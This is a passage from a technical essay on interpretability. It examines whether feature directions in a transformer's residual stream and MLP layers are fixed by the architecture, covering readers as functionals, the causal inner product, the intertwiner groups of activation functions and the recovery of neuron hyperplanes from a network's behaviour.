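$$\max(0,\; c_2 - c_3).$$

We can describe the neuron as reading the strength of the second feature if we use the code (2, 1, 0), but with (3, 2, 1) we have to describe it as reading the second strength minus the third. Both descriptions correctly give 1. The reason to prefer the first is that it is simpler, not that the neuron received a 1 for the second feature and a 0 for the third. A preference for few active features would also select (2, 1, 0), but that preference is an additional assumption.

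A linear reader doesn't favour either code even in this weaker sense, because the contributions add up correctly in both. If $x = \alpha_1 f_1 + \alpha_2 f_2 + \cdots$, then

$$rx = \alpha_1\,(rf_1) + \alpha_2\,(rf_2) + \cdots$$

for every dictionary that reproduces $x$. In the example, the first code explains the reading of 1 as 0 + 1 + 0, and the second explains it as 0 + 2 − 1. The coordinate axes explain it as 0 + 1. Researchers often divide a model's score for a token into contributions from dictionary entries. When these add up to the right total, that confirms the arithmetic but is no evidence for the dictionary, since any other exact dictionary would pass the same check. If the dictionary reproduces the activation only approximately, there is one more term for the error.

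The example also shows why linear readers cannot recover each strength separately. A linear reader's values on $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ always sum to zero, so a reader that gives 1 on $u_1$ and 0 on $u_2$ must give −1 on $u_3$. It therefore measures $c_1 - c_3$ rather than $c_1$.

### A reader fixes a functional, not a direction

A row of a trained layer determines exactly which stream vectors give the same reading. For example, the row (3, −1) gives 5 on (2, 1), (3, 4) and (1, −2), which all lie on the line $3x_1 - x_2 = 5$. Other readings correspond to lines parallel to this one. In a stream of width d, the sets of vectors with equal readings are hyperplanes, which are flat and have one dimension fewer than the stream.

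The lines don't determine which vector an earlier layer adds when the feature is present. Adding (1, 2) raises the reading by 1, and so does adding (0, −1) or (0.3, −0.1). The last vector is parallel to the row and is the shortest one with this effect, but only in these coordinates. In the re-based network, the row is (4, −5), while the direction that was parallel to it is now (5, 2), about 73 degrees away. If we chose the feature direction by taking the shortest vector, we would therefore choose a different one in each network.

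Yao and colleagues prove that no rule that uses only the functional can do better. A two-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. The row (1, 0) reads the first coordinate. Changing the basis by sending $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ leaves that coordinate, and therefore the row, unchanged. A rule that depends only on the row must then return the same vector before and after the change. If the rule is also equivariant, the change must leave that vector in place. The change moves every vector whose first coordinate isn't zero, so the rule can only return a vector whose first coordinate is zero. The row gives zero on any such vector, so the vector can't be a direction that the row detects.

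An inner product solves this problem because it lets us choose the vector perpendicular to the lines. We can get an inner product from the data. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the stream vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together. Under re-basing, the vector $\Sigma r^T$ becomes $A\Sigma r^T$, as a feature direction should. However, this vector depends on the texts used to compute $\Sigma$, and it may not be the one the earlier layers write.

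A feature's direction also does not determine the functional that measures its strength, because that functional depends on the other entries in the dictionary. In the dictionary with entries (1, 1) and (1, −1), the strength of (1, 1) in the vector $(x_1, x_2)$ is $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$. In the dictionary with entries (1, 1) and (1, 0), it is $x_2$. For the activation (2, 1), these formulas give strengths of 1.5 and 1. "Removing" the feature from this activation is therefore ambiguous, since it leaves (0.5, −0.5) with the first dictionary and (1, 0) with the second.

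Researchers often use functionals and directions interchangeably because both are lists of d numbers. A linear probe is a functional fitted to detect a property in the activations, while a steering vector is a direction added to them to change the model's behaviour. Yao and colleagues cite work that compares probes and steering vectors by cosine similarity and adds probe weights to the stream as steering vectors. Such steering may work well, but it relies on the inner product of the stored coordinates. So does the common practice of penalising the squared length of a probe's weights during fitting.

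They extend the criticism to researchers who find a direction in one layer and reuse it in another, since the two layers might have different symmetries. This objection is weaker for the residual stream, because the skip connection forces all layers to share a single change of basis $A$, so a vector transforms the same way at every depth. The reuse may still fail, but only because later layers use the direction differently.

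A probe also differs from a reader inside the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims that the literature often merges: that a feature can be decoded linearly from a representation, and that later computation uses it. Probes support only the first claim. They can also miss a feature that they would find if it were defined slightly differently. In a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black from white pieces with 62–75% accuracy, but they distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

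### Do linear readers force features into fixed subspaces?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue for a stronger connection between readers and feature directions in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They note that transformers pass information through linear interfaces (the unembedding and the product $W_O W_V$ in attention heads) and conclude that any feature read through such an interface must occupy the same linear subspace in every context. On this view, probes and sparse autoencoders work because of the transformer's architecture.

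They call a feature *communicable* if it takes the same value in at least two different contexts and a linear interface can decode it. For the interface $W$, this means that there is a fixed row $\phi$ such that

$$\phi W h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad \text{for all contexts } c,$$

where $h(c)$ is the stream vector, $f(c)$ is the value of the feature and $g$ turns that value into a number. The theorem states that for every communicable feature there is a subspace $S_f$, independent of context, that contains the feature-relevant part of $h(c)$ whenever the context expresses the feature.

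The proof combines $\phi$ and $W$ into one functional $w = \phi W$. If two contexts give the same reading, $w$ is zero on the difference between their stream vectors. Saurez and colleagues then split each stream vector into a relevant part, which gives the whole reading, and an irrelevant part, on which $w$ is zero. $S_f$ is the span of the relevant parts, meaning all sums of their multiples.

The weak step is the claim that this split is unique. For $w = (3, -1)$ and the stream vector (2, 1), the relevant part could be (2, 1), with nothing left over, or (5/3, 0), with (1/3, 1) left over, or (1.5, −0.5), with (0.5, 1.5) left over. In each case, the relevant part has a dot product of 5 with $w$, and the remainder has a dot product of 0. If we always choose a multiple of one fixed vector, $S_f$ is a line, and almost any line works. If we always choose the entire stream vector, $S_f$ can be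 the whole space.

Requiring the two parts to be perpendicular makes the split unique, and here it gives (1.5, −0.5). But perpendicularity again depends on the inner product, so the same procedure in the re-based network gives a vector that corresponds to about (1.10, −1.71) in the original coordinates. Two networks with identical outputs would then have different subspaces for the same feature.

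The theorem then shows only that one functional detects the feature in every context, which the definition of a communicable feature already assumes. Earlier layers could still write the feature along different directions. If they add (1, 2) in one context and (0, −1) in another, the output of the reader (3, −1) rises by 1 in both.

The paper's experiment tests a more modest claim. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 · 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. They replaced the linear unembedding with an MLP and separately trained a linear probe on the same hidden states, without its training affecting the transformer. On held-out problems, the MLP reached about 95% accuracy and the probe about 20%, compared with about 1% for guessing.

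With some random seeds, however, the network arranged its embeddings in a circle, a structure known from earlier work on modular arithmetic, and in exactly those runs the linear probe also succeeded. So a network without a linear unembedding can learn a linearly decodable solution, but it doesn't have to. A small example shows how an MLP can decode an answer that a linear probe can't. Let the stream be (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for one answer and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for the other. No single line separates the two answers, but an MLP can compute ReLU$(x_1 + x_2)$ + ReLU$(-x_1 - x_2)$, which is 2 for the first answer and 0 for the second.

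The experiment supports the conclusion that linear readers constrain what must be linearly decodable. If the unembedding must turn the final stream into token scores with one matrix, the information that distinguishes the correct token must be linearly decodable. The result is weaker evidence about intermediate layers. An MLP head also starts with a linear reader, so the nonlinear step after reading made the difference. Most readers inside an ordinary transformer are also followed by such a step, and what a layer eventually computes need not be linearly decodable from its input. Saurez and colleagues exempt features that work through the nonlinear choice of where to attend. Their description of the experiment also omits the number of seeds and results for matching runs with a linear head.

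They also propose that a token supplies the direction of its own feature, so that the activation for "France" points along the France direction. In four of their datasets, 86% to 98% of attention heads in LLaMA3-8B gave activations for a class name that were more similar to descriptions of that class than to descriptions of other classes. This is evidence of a regularity in the trained model, but it doesn't show that the architecture requires it, because the proof assumes that such a token expresses little besides its main feature. The similarity measure is again the cosine, which depends on the basis.

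### Choosing angles with the causal inner product

If comparing features requires an inner product and re-basing doesn't provide one, a natural response is to choose one for a stated reason. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, do this for the last layer. They write the probability of the next word $y$ after the context $x$ as

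$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^T \gamma(y)\big),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the vector that the unembedding reads and $\gamma(y)$ is the row for the word $y$, written as a column. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, which re-basing leaves the same, so it cannot determine the angles.

They represent a concept such as male–female by the difference between the $\gamma$ vectors of pairs such as "king" and "queen". This difference is a functional, since applying it to the stream gives the logit of "queen" minus the logit of "king". Steering requires a direction that changes this reading without affecting unrelated concepts. Suppose that in two dimensions the functional for gender is (1, 0) and the one for language is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the stream raises both readings by 1. The right direction for steering gender is (1, −1), which raises the gender reading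 by 1 and leaves the language reading unchanged.

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English–French and English–Russian are not separable, because an English word cannot change into French and Russian at once. They call an inner product causal if it makes the functionals of separable concepts perpendicular. They prove that, with enough separable concepts, such an inner product turns each concept's functional into its steering direction. In the example, it turns (1, 0) into a multiple of (1, −1).

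Finding this inner product directly would require the functionals of very many concepts. Park and colleagues assume instead that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Under this assumption, one suitable choice is

$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^T\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \gamma',$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The steering direction for a concept with functional $\bar\gamma$ is then $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$.

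Unlike the ordinary inner product, this one gives the same angles in every re-based version of the network, because the covariance matrix changes along with the word vectors. Other inner products share this property, such as one that weights words by their frequency in real text. Even if the assumption holds, the right angles between d concepts leave d numbers undetermined (4,096 for the model in the experiments). Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them to the simplest values.

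*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this choice by moving words and contexts into a shared space where the ordinary inner product matches the causal inner product. This is a change of basis, so the model's outputs stay the same and only the measured angles change.

Park and colleagues tested the proposal on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between paired words aligned with the concept's average difference much better than differences between random words did. Most pairs of separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Adding the male–female steering direction after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and, at the highest strength, pushed "king" out of the top five.

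The right angles are weak evidence that the inner product captures meaning. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 1/64, so almost any two directions are close to perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2025 critique by Golechha and colleagues, reports that the structure appears "practically everywhere", including where it should not appear. Multiplying by the inverse covariance can also produce right angles by itself, because it removes correlations between coordinates.

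The steering result is also less surprising than it looks. In the last layer, adding a vector $v$ changes the score of "queen" relative to "king" by exactly $v^T(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}))$. For $v = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$, this change is positive whenever the pair's difference points roughly the same way as the concept's average, as measured by the causal inner product. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that word pairs share a functional. That is a real finding about the trained model, but steering could also succeed with many other inner products.

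Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers to future work. Lee and colleagues point out that this excludes the layers where, in experiments, linear decoding is usually clearest and steering most effective. The last layer has a single reader, whose rows correspond to known words, so we can say in advance which concepts ought to be separable. In the middle of the network, many readers share the stream, and most of their rows have no agreed meaning that we could use to define the angles.

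## Activation functions fix the axes of the MLP's hidden layer

Changing the basis works for the residual stream because matrices both write to it and read from it. In an MLP's hidden layer, the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ still reads the hidden vector, but an elementwise activation function writes it, which removes almost all of the freedom to change basis.

### Moving a matrix through an activation function

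Let $z = W_{\text{in}}\hat{x} + b_1$ be the vector that enters the activation function $s$, with one coordinate for each of the n neurons. To change the basis by an invertible matrix $A$, we replace $W_{\text{in}}$ by $AW_{\text{in}}$ and $b_1$ by $Ab_1$, so that $s$ receives $Az$ instead of $z$. The output matrix can compensate if there is an invertible matrix $B$ with

$$s(Az) = B\,s(z) \quad \text{for all } z,$$

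because $W_{\text{out}}B^{-1}$ then gives the same output as before. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of matrices $A$ that meet this condition the intertwiner group of $s$.

For most common activation functions, only one $B$ is possible for a given $A$. If $z$ is the j-th unit vector, then $Az$ is the j-th column of $A$. Setting $z$ to each unit vector in turn therefore gives $s(A) = B\,s(I)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $s$ acts on each entry. ReLU leaves $I$ unchanged, so $B$ would have to be $A$ with its negative entries replaced by zeros.

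This candidate can fail when the rotation is by 45 degrees. ReLU turns $x = (0, -1)$ into (0, 0). The rotation sends $x$ to (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). Every matrix sends (0, 0) to (0, 0), so no $B$ can give (0.71, 0).

A more flexible later layer wouldn't help either. Take the inputs (−1, 1) and (0, 0). In the original network, ReLU turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1) and leaves (0, 0) unchanged, so their hidden vectors differ. The rotation sends (−1, 1) to (−1.41, 0), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). The rotated network therefore gives both inputs the same hidden vector, and nothing that reads only this vector can tell them apart.

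Han could undo the rotation of a small classifier's hidden layer because the rotation came after the ReLU. A rotation at that point amounts to inserting a matrix that an ordinary MLP does not have between the ReLU and the next layer.

The same distinction matters when comparing networks. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) report in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that Raghu and colleagues wanted similarity scores to ignore all invertible linear maps because a following linear layer could reverse them. Later layers could therefore use the transformed activations, but the earlier layers might not be able to produce them.

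### Which matrices pass through

Any matrix that mixes coordinates fails in the same way as the rotation. If one coordinate of the new hidden vector is ReLU$(az_1 + bz_2)$, with $a$ and $b$ both nonzero, it bends along the line $az_1 + bz_2 = 0$. But $B$ can only form sums of multiples of ReLU$(z_1)$ and ReLU$(z_2)$, which bend only along $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 0$.

Godfrey and colleagues prove this for every elementwise function that isn't constant or linear and has a derivative at all but finitely many points. They compare the slopes on both sides of the condition. Taking the derivative of coordinate $i$ with respect to $z_j$ gives

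$$s'\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}z_k\Big)\,a_{ij} = b_{ij}\,s'(z_j).$$

Suppose that $a_{ij}$ is not zero and that row $i$ of $A$ has another nonzero entry $a_{ik}$. If we vary $z_k$ and hold $z_j$ fixed, the right side stays the same, but the left side changes because $s$ is nonlinear, so its slope varies. This contradicts the equation, so each row of $A$ has exactly one nonzero entry. Since $A$ is invertible, these entries are in different columns. Such a matrix can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by its own factor.

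A scaling factor $\lambda$ passes through an activation function $s$ if there is a number $\mu$ with $s(\lambda t) = \mu\,s(t)$ for all $t$. Every positive factor passes through ReLU, but no negative factor does. The table combines results for common functions.

| Activation function | What $A$ may do | Matching $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (identity) | anything invertible | $A$ |
| ReLU | reorder neurons, multiply by positive factors | $A$ |
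| Leaky ReLU (slope between 0 and 1 for negative inputs) | reorder, multiply by positive factors | $A$ |
| Sigmoid | reorder | $A$ |
| GELU | reorder | $A$ |
| Gaussian, proportional to $e^{-t^2/2}$ | reorder, flip signs | $A$ with all signs positive |
| Power $t^k$ with $k \ge 2$ | reorder, multiply by nonzero factors | each entry of $A$ to the power $k$ |

The condition doesn't allow a constant alongside $B$, so the table slightly understates how freely the basis can change in some networks. For example, sigmoid$(-t)$ = 1 − sigmoid$(t)$, so a later layer with a bias can compensate for a sign flip, though the flip still doesn't mix the neurons.

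For ReLU, the group is also enough to recover the axes. Godfrey and colleagues prove that it consists of exactly those matrices that map the set of positive half-axes to itself. They also prove that any finite set of half-lines that the group maps to itself lies along the coordinate axes. The half-line through (1, 1), for example, can't belong to such a set, because multiplying the first coordinate by 2, 3, 4 and so on gives a different half-line each time.

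GELU is defined as $t\,\Phi(t)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $t$. Doubling the input multiplies the output by 2.32 at $t = 1$ and by 0.29 at $t = -1$, so no single factor holds for all inputs. However, GELU is close to ReLU for inputs far from zero, so rescaling is still approximately possible. Godfrey and colleagues measured the difference between GELU$(\lambda t)$ and $\lambda$ GELU$(t)$ for normally distributed inputs. For large $\lambda$, the root mean square of this difference is about $0.127\lambda$, which is 18% of the root mean square of GELU$(\lambda t)$.

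GELU allows fewer changes of basis than ReLU, but its group of allowed changes doesn't determine the axes as ReLU's does. Reordering the coordinates also leaves the half-line through (1, 1, …, 1) in place. The axes are special for GELU because the function acts on each coordinate separately, and one can't infer this from the list of permitted matrices alone.

The group also doesn't measure how strongly a function distinguishes the axes. A leaky ReLU with slope 0.9 for negative inputs has the same group as ReLU, but it equals $0.9t + 0.1\,\text{ReLU}(t)$, which is almost linear. If we rotate its input and apply the inverse rotation to its output, the linear part is unchanged, so the result differs from the original output by only a tenth as much as it would with ReLU.

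Without the activation function, the MLP computes $W_{\text{out}}(W_{\text{in}}\hat{x} + b_1) + b_2$, and every invertible $A$ cancels, as in the residual stream. For a hidden layer with 2,048 neurons, we can then choose about 4.2 million numbers in $A$. With ReLU, we can choose only 2,048 positive factors and the order of the neurons, and with GELU, only the order.

Gated units fix their axes in a different way. In SwiGLU, neuron $i$ computes SiLU$(g_i)\,u_i$, where $g$ and $u$ are two linear readings of the stream and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, $t$ times the sigmoid of $t$. Suppose we replace $u_1$ by $u_1 + u_2$. The first neuron then computes

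$$\text{SiLU}(g_1)\,u_1 + \text{SiLU}(g_1)\,u_2,$$

and a matrix can't in general produce the second term from the original SiLU$(g_1)\,u_1$ and SiLU$(g_2)\,u_2$. We can multiply each $u_i$ by any nonzero factor, including a negative one, and let the output matrix divide by it. The gates $g_i$ don't have this freedom, because SiLU doesn't let a factor through. We can also reorder the neurons if we reorder both readings together.

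If we removed SiLU but kept the multiplication, $g_1(u_1 + u_2)$ would still contain the unwanted product $g_1u_2$. So removing the activation function would let us choose any basis for the hidden layer of an ordinary MLP, but not of a gated one.

### Rotating the hidden layers of trained networks

The algebra rules out exact compensation, but a trained network might still recover most of its accuracy after a rotation. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a five-layer convolutional image classifier with ReLU activations and no skip connections, trained to about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. They multiplied the weights and biases that feed one activation function by a random matrix, froze the network up to that layer, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. In ten runs with different random seeds, the network lost much less accuracy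 when the matrix came from the intertwiner group than when it was a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection).

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, also find that arbitrary rotations of hidden layers can't be undone, unlike in linear networks. Networks that started from different random weights did not converge to a unique basis, even when they were WideResNets, which are unusually wide image networks. When two networks shared a few frozen early layers, the correlation between their bases rose significantly. So the activation function prevents a network from rotating its axes freely, but it doesn't determine what each neuron responds to.

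Other evidence suggests more agreement between networks. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, matched the neurons of separately trained image networks and measured how the match changed as they gradually changed the basis. The networks' axes aligned better than chance, even though the networks differed in random starting weights, design and training data. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' finding, because two bases can be similar without being the same.

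Godfrey and colleagues tested how similar trained networks are by joining the early layers of one to the later layers of another, with a trainable matrix in between. With an unrestricted linear map, the combined network almost matched the originals, which had 91.3% accuracy. When the matrix could only reorder and positively rescale the channels (the convolutional counterpart of neurons), accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers they tried. Rank-one matrices, which have more adjustable numbers but mix channels, did much worse. Order and scale thus account for much, but not all, of the difference between these networks.

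Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on vision transformers, which process images in a similar way to language models, and placed the matrix after each block. Reordering and rescaling the coordinates there led to large losses. They expected this because the blocks don't end in an activation function, so nothing prevents two networks from using different mixtures of the coordinates.

### Are single neurons easier to interpret than mixtures?

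Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random combinations of neurons. According to Godfrey and colleagues, many different combinations appeared to be semantically coherent, which gave no reason to prefer single neurons. Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, later used a more formal measure and found an advantage for single neurons.

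Bau and colleagues used images in which people had marked the regions that show particular colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, their method marks the regions where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. The unit counts as a detector for a concept if its regions and the concept's overlap by more than 4% of their combined area. They applied this method to the fifth layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and gradually rotated the layer's activations away from the axes. The number of interpretable units decreased as the rotation increased.

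This test only redescribes the activations, so a decrease shows that these concepts lie closer to the axes than to random directions, but not that the activation function is responsible. Godfrey and colleagues therefore compared an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU after each block's addition to the stream, with a version trained without that ReLU. Rotation reduced the share of interpretable units in the ordinary network but not in the modified one. The share rose with rotation in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point.

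The comparison between the two ResNets is good evidence that the ReLU makes concepts align more closely with the axes, because the change to the design was so specific. However, the network without the ReLU also had far fewer units that matched any concept in any given basis. Results from inside the residual blocks fit the explanation less well. There, the share of interpretable units tended to rise with rotation in both ResNets, which Godfrey and colleagues call surprising.

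A test that needs no list of concepts would avoid some of these difficulties. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) measures how densely activations cluster around the directions that an activation function distinguishes. The density near these directions should be unusually high or low if the activations depend on them, and show no such pattern otherwise.

### Hidden neurons and residual coordinates

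The intertwiner condition has to hold for every possible input $z$, but a transformer's hidden layer receives only some of them. If the stream has 512 dimensions and the hidden layer has 2,048 neurons, the inputs lie in a slice of at most 512 dimensions, and real text produces only part of that slice. A change of basis could therefore work on all the inputs that occur even if it fails on others.

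This can happen when a ReLU never switches off. Suppose two neurons receive only the inputs (3, 1) and (5, 2). The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns these into (4, 1) and (7, 2). All the numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the next layer can apply the inverse matrix to recover the original values.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, account for this by considering only neurons that a network *uses*. A ReLU neuron is used if its input crosses zero on the data and its output matters to the next layer. The paper compares two networks that solve the same task. It calls them weakly aligned at a given point if an affine map (a matrix and a constant) that loses no information turns one network's activations into the other's. It calls them strongly aligned if each coordinate in one network is a multiple of a coordinate in the other.

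They prove that if two transformers are weakly aligned both before and after an MLP, each used neuron in one has its own matching neuron in the other. In the ReLU proof, a used neuron makes the MLP's output bend at the inputs where the neuron switches on, and an affine map that loses no information can't remove a bend. The other MLP's output must therefore bend at the same inputs, which requires a neuron that switches there. The proof for softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, uses curvature instead of bends.

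Yamins and Nayebi use re-basing to prove that weak alignment does not imply strong alignment for the residual stream. With the matrix $A$ from the earlier examples, the new coordinates are $2x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$, and neither is a multiple of an old coordinate.

This proof relies on the same idealization as the invariance argument. The result about MLP neurons goes beyond the intertwiner theorem because it also applies to networks not related by a known change of basis. But it assumes exact weak alignment, which separately trained networks almost never have. For simpler layered networks, Yamins and Nayebi prove that many used neurons must still match approximately if the errors are small enough, though they don't calculate the constants that determine how small. They also expect real networks to use a moderate or high share of their neurons, but leave measuring it to future experiments.

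Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found no matching axes in vision transformers, but Yamins and Nayebi argue that tests on residual coordinates would miss axes that exist inside the MLPs.

### A fixed axis can carry several features

These results all concern the hidden layer, and their implications for the residual stream also depend on $W_{\text{in}}$. Elhage and colleagues point out that even within the hidden layer, features need not line up with the privileged axes.

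For example, let $a$ be the strength of a feature for French text and $b$ the strength of one for computer code, each either 0 or 2. Suppose that two neurons compute

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(a - 1).$$

Each neuron switches on for some inputs and off for others, so the network uses both axes if the next layer reads both neurons. French text alone gives the hidden vector (1, 1), and code alone gives (1, 0). The first neuron responds equally to French and code, and the direction for French lies halfway between the two axes.

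Another network could combine French with a different feature. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that such differences might explain why deeper layers of separately trained networks match less well when their neurons can only be reordered and rescaled. If the networks combine features in their neurons differently, no reordering of the neurons can make the networks match.

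## What the MLP's nonlinearity fixes in the residual stream

Each hidden neuron takes its input from the residual stream through one row of $W_{\text{in}}$, which is a reading functional on the stream. An activation function that stops us from mixing neurons also stops us from mixing these rows. GPT-2 small has a stream of width 768 and 12 MLPs with 3,072 neurons each, which gives 36,864 functionals, or 48 per dimension of the stream.

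If the MLPs' behaviour determines these functionals, the stream has a lot of structure that no change of basis can remove. But a functional isn't a direction, so this structure may not determine the feature directions.

### Each neuron bends along a hyperplane

Without normalization, a ReLU neuron with row $w$ and bias $b$ computes ReLU$(wx + b)$. Its output is zero on one side of the hyperplane $wx + b = 0$ and rises linearly on the other. For $w = (3, -1)$ and $b = -5$, the hyperplane is the line through (2, 1) and (3, 4).

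This line determines $w$ and $b$ up to a common factor. A positive factor only rescales the neuron's output, because ReLU$(ct) = c\,$ReLU$(t)$ for $c > 0$. A negative factor would switch which side of the line is active. The linear part of the layer's output usually determines the sign, but the bend alone does not, since ReLU$(t)$ and ReLU$(-t)$ differ only by the linear function $t$.

A change of basis moves the hyperplane along with the stream, so the hyperplane is equivariant, unlike a coordinate axis. For example, the matrix $A$ with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) turns the row into (4, −5), and the new line $4y_1 - 5y_2 = 5$ passes through (5, 3) and (10, 7), the images of the two old points.

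The same $A$ applies to all 36,864 neurons. We can choose it so that 768 independent functionals each read one coordinate, but this choice also determines the rows of the other 36,096 in the new basis. $A$ has 589,824 entries and the rows have 28.3 million, so the choice of basis accounts for one forty-eighth of the entries in the rows.

GPT-2 uses GELU, which bends gradually. Most of its curvature lies in a slab around the hyperplane. Doubling $w$ and $b$ halves the slab's thickness, so GELU also fixes the scale of the functional.

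### Recovering the hyperplanes from a network's behaviour

Anyone with the weights can read the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ directly, but it is less obvious whether different rows could have produced the same behaviour. If they could, the rows would be as arbitrary as the stream's coordinates.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) shows that one can often recover a network's weights from its outputs alone. A ReLU network is linear except where some neuron switches on or off. The algorithm evaluates the network along random lines, uses a kind of binary search to find the points where the slope changes, and fits a hyperplane at each one. A first-layer neuron switches along a complete hyperplane, while a later neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary. The algorithm therefore identifies first-layer neurons by testing whether the slope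 also changes at distant points on the fitted hyperplane. This gives the rows of the first layer's weight matrix up to scale and sign. The algorithm then uses the bends in the next layer's boundaries to recover the signs and the weights between the layers.

Their theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks, except for a set that random weights have zero probability of producing. It assumes that the slope changes at every boundary and that the boundaries of any two connected neurons intersect. Random weights have a nonzero probability of violating the second assumption. For example, if one neuron is always off when the other is on, a small change in the weight between them doesn't affect any output.

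In experiments, the algorithm very accurately recovered the first layer of small networks, including some trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The other layers were only ten neurons wide, and the algorithm sometimes missed a small fraction of the second layer's weights. Rolnick and Körding expected the method to work for networks with skip connections after slight modifications, but they didn't test this, and their networks had no attention layers.

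Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, prove a result for architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output. For each such architecture, there is a ReLU network whose function determines its weights, up to the order and positive scale of the neurons, when compared with almost all other networks of that architecture. Rolnick and Körding cite the result as holding for every architecture, but the proof requires the restriction on widths, and a transformer's MLP widens by a factor of four. The theorem also guarantees only one such network per architecture, which need not resemble a trained one.

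Some networks have rows that their function doesn't uniquely determine, and these are easy to construct. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) inserts neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. These neurons leave the function unchanged, so no amount of testing could recover their hyperplanes. The paper also duplicates neurons and halves their outgoing weights, which is harmless here because both copies have the same hyperplane. *Functional Dimension of Feedfoward ReLU neural networks* (2022) shows that the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function depends on the weights themselves. Uniqueness therefore has to be checked for each particular network, and counting its weights isn't enough.

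### How much nonlinearity it takes to fix a direction

Without an activation function, the MLP multiplies the stream by the product $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$. *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues, 2016) notes that such a product never determines its factors. If the output is $x_1 + x_2$, the hidden units may read $x_1$ and $x_2$, or $2x_1$ and $x_2 - x_1$, so a linear reader fixes no directions.

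Suppose instead that the hidden units square their readings and the output is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. This function is nonlinear, but it still doesn't single out the axes. With the diagonal readings

$$u = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2},$$

it equals $u^2 + v^2$, and the same happens for every orthonormal basis, that is, every basis of perpendicular vectors of length one. None of them produces a cross term such as $uv$. The function determines lengths and angles, so it reduces the allowed changes of basis from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections. Among the directions themselves it has no favourites.

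Now add a second output, $x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$. In the diagonal readings it becomes

$$1.5u^2 + 1.5v^2 - uv,$$

which has a cross term. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ produces a cross term of size $|\sin 2\theta|$, which vanishes only at multiples of 90 degrees. The two outputs together therefore leave only the coordinate axes, up to order and scale. The second output couldn't have done this alone, because replacing $x_2$ by $\sqrt2\,x_2$ turns it into a plain sum of squares.

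These directions don't depend on the coordinates we started with. After re-basing by $A$, the two outputs are

$$2y_1^2 - 6y_1y_2 + 5y_2^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3y_1^2 - 10y_1y_2 + 9y_2^2.$$

The only basis in which neither has a cross term consists of multiples of $A(1, 0) = (2, 1)$ and $A(0, 1) = (1, 1)$.

In higher dimensions, two quadratic outputs fix every axis only if the ratio between their coefficients is different for each axis. With $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 2x_3^2$, we can still rotate the first two axes within their plane without changing either output. Even when all the ratios differ, the two outputs single out only one basis, and so at most d directions.

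### Many neurons and the Hessian

An MLP can fix more functionals than the stream has dimensions because its curvature changes from place to place. Consider one output of an MLP with smooth activation function $s$,

$$f(x) = \sum_j c_j\, s(w_j x + b_j).$$

Its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is

$$H(x) = \sum_j c_j\, s''(w_j x + b_j)\; w_j^T w_j.$$

The matrix $w_j^T w_j$ contains the products of all pairs of entries of $w_j$. If $w_j$ is (3, −1), the matrix has rows (9, −3) and (−3, 1). Every row is a multiple of $w_j$, so the matrix has rank one. Changing $x$ changes the coefficients in front of these matrices, but not the matrices themselves.

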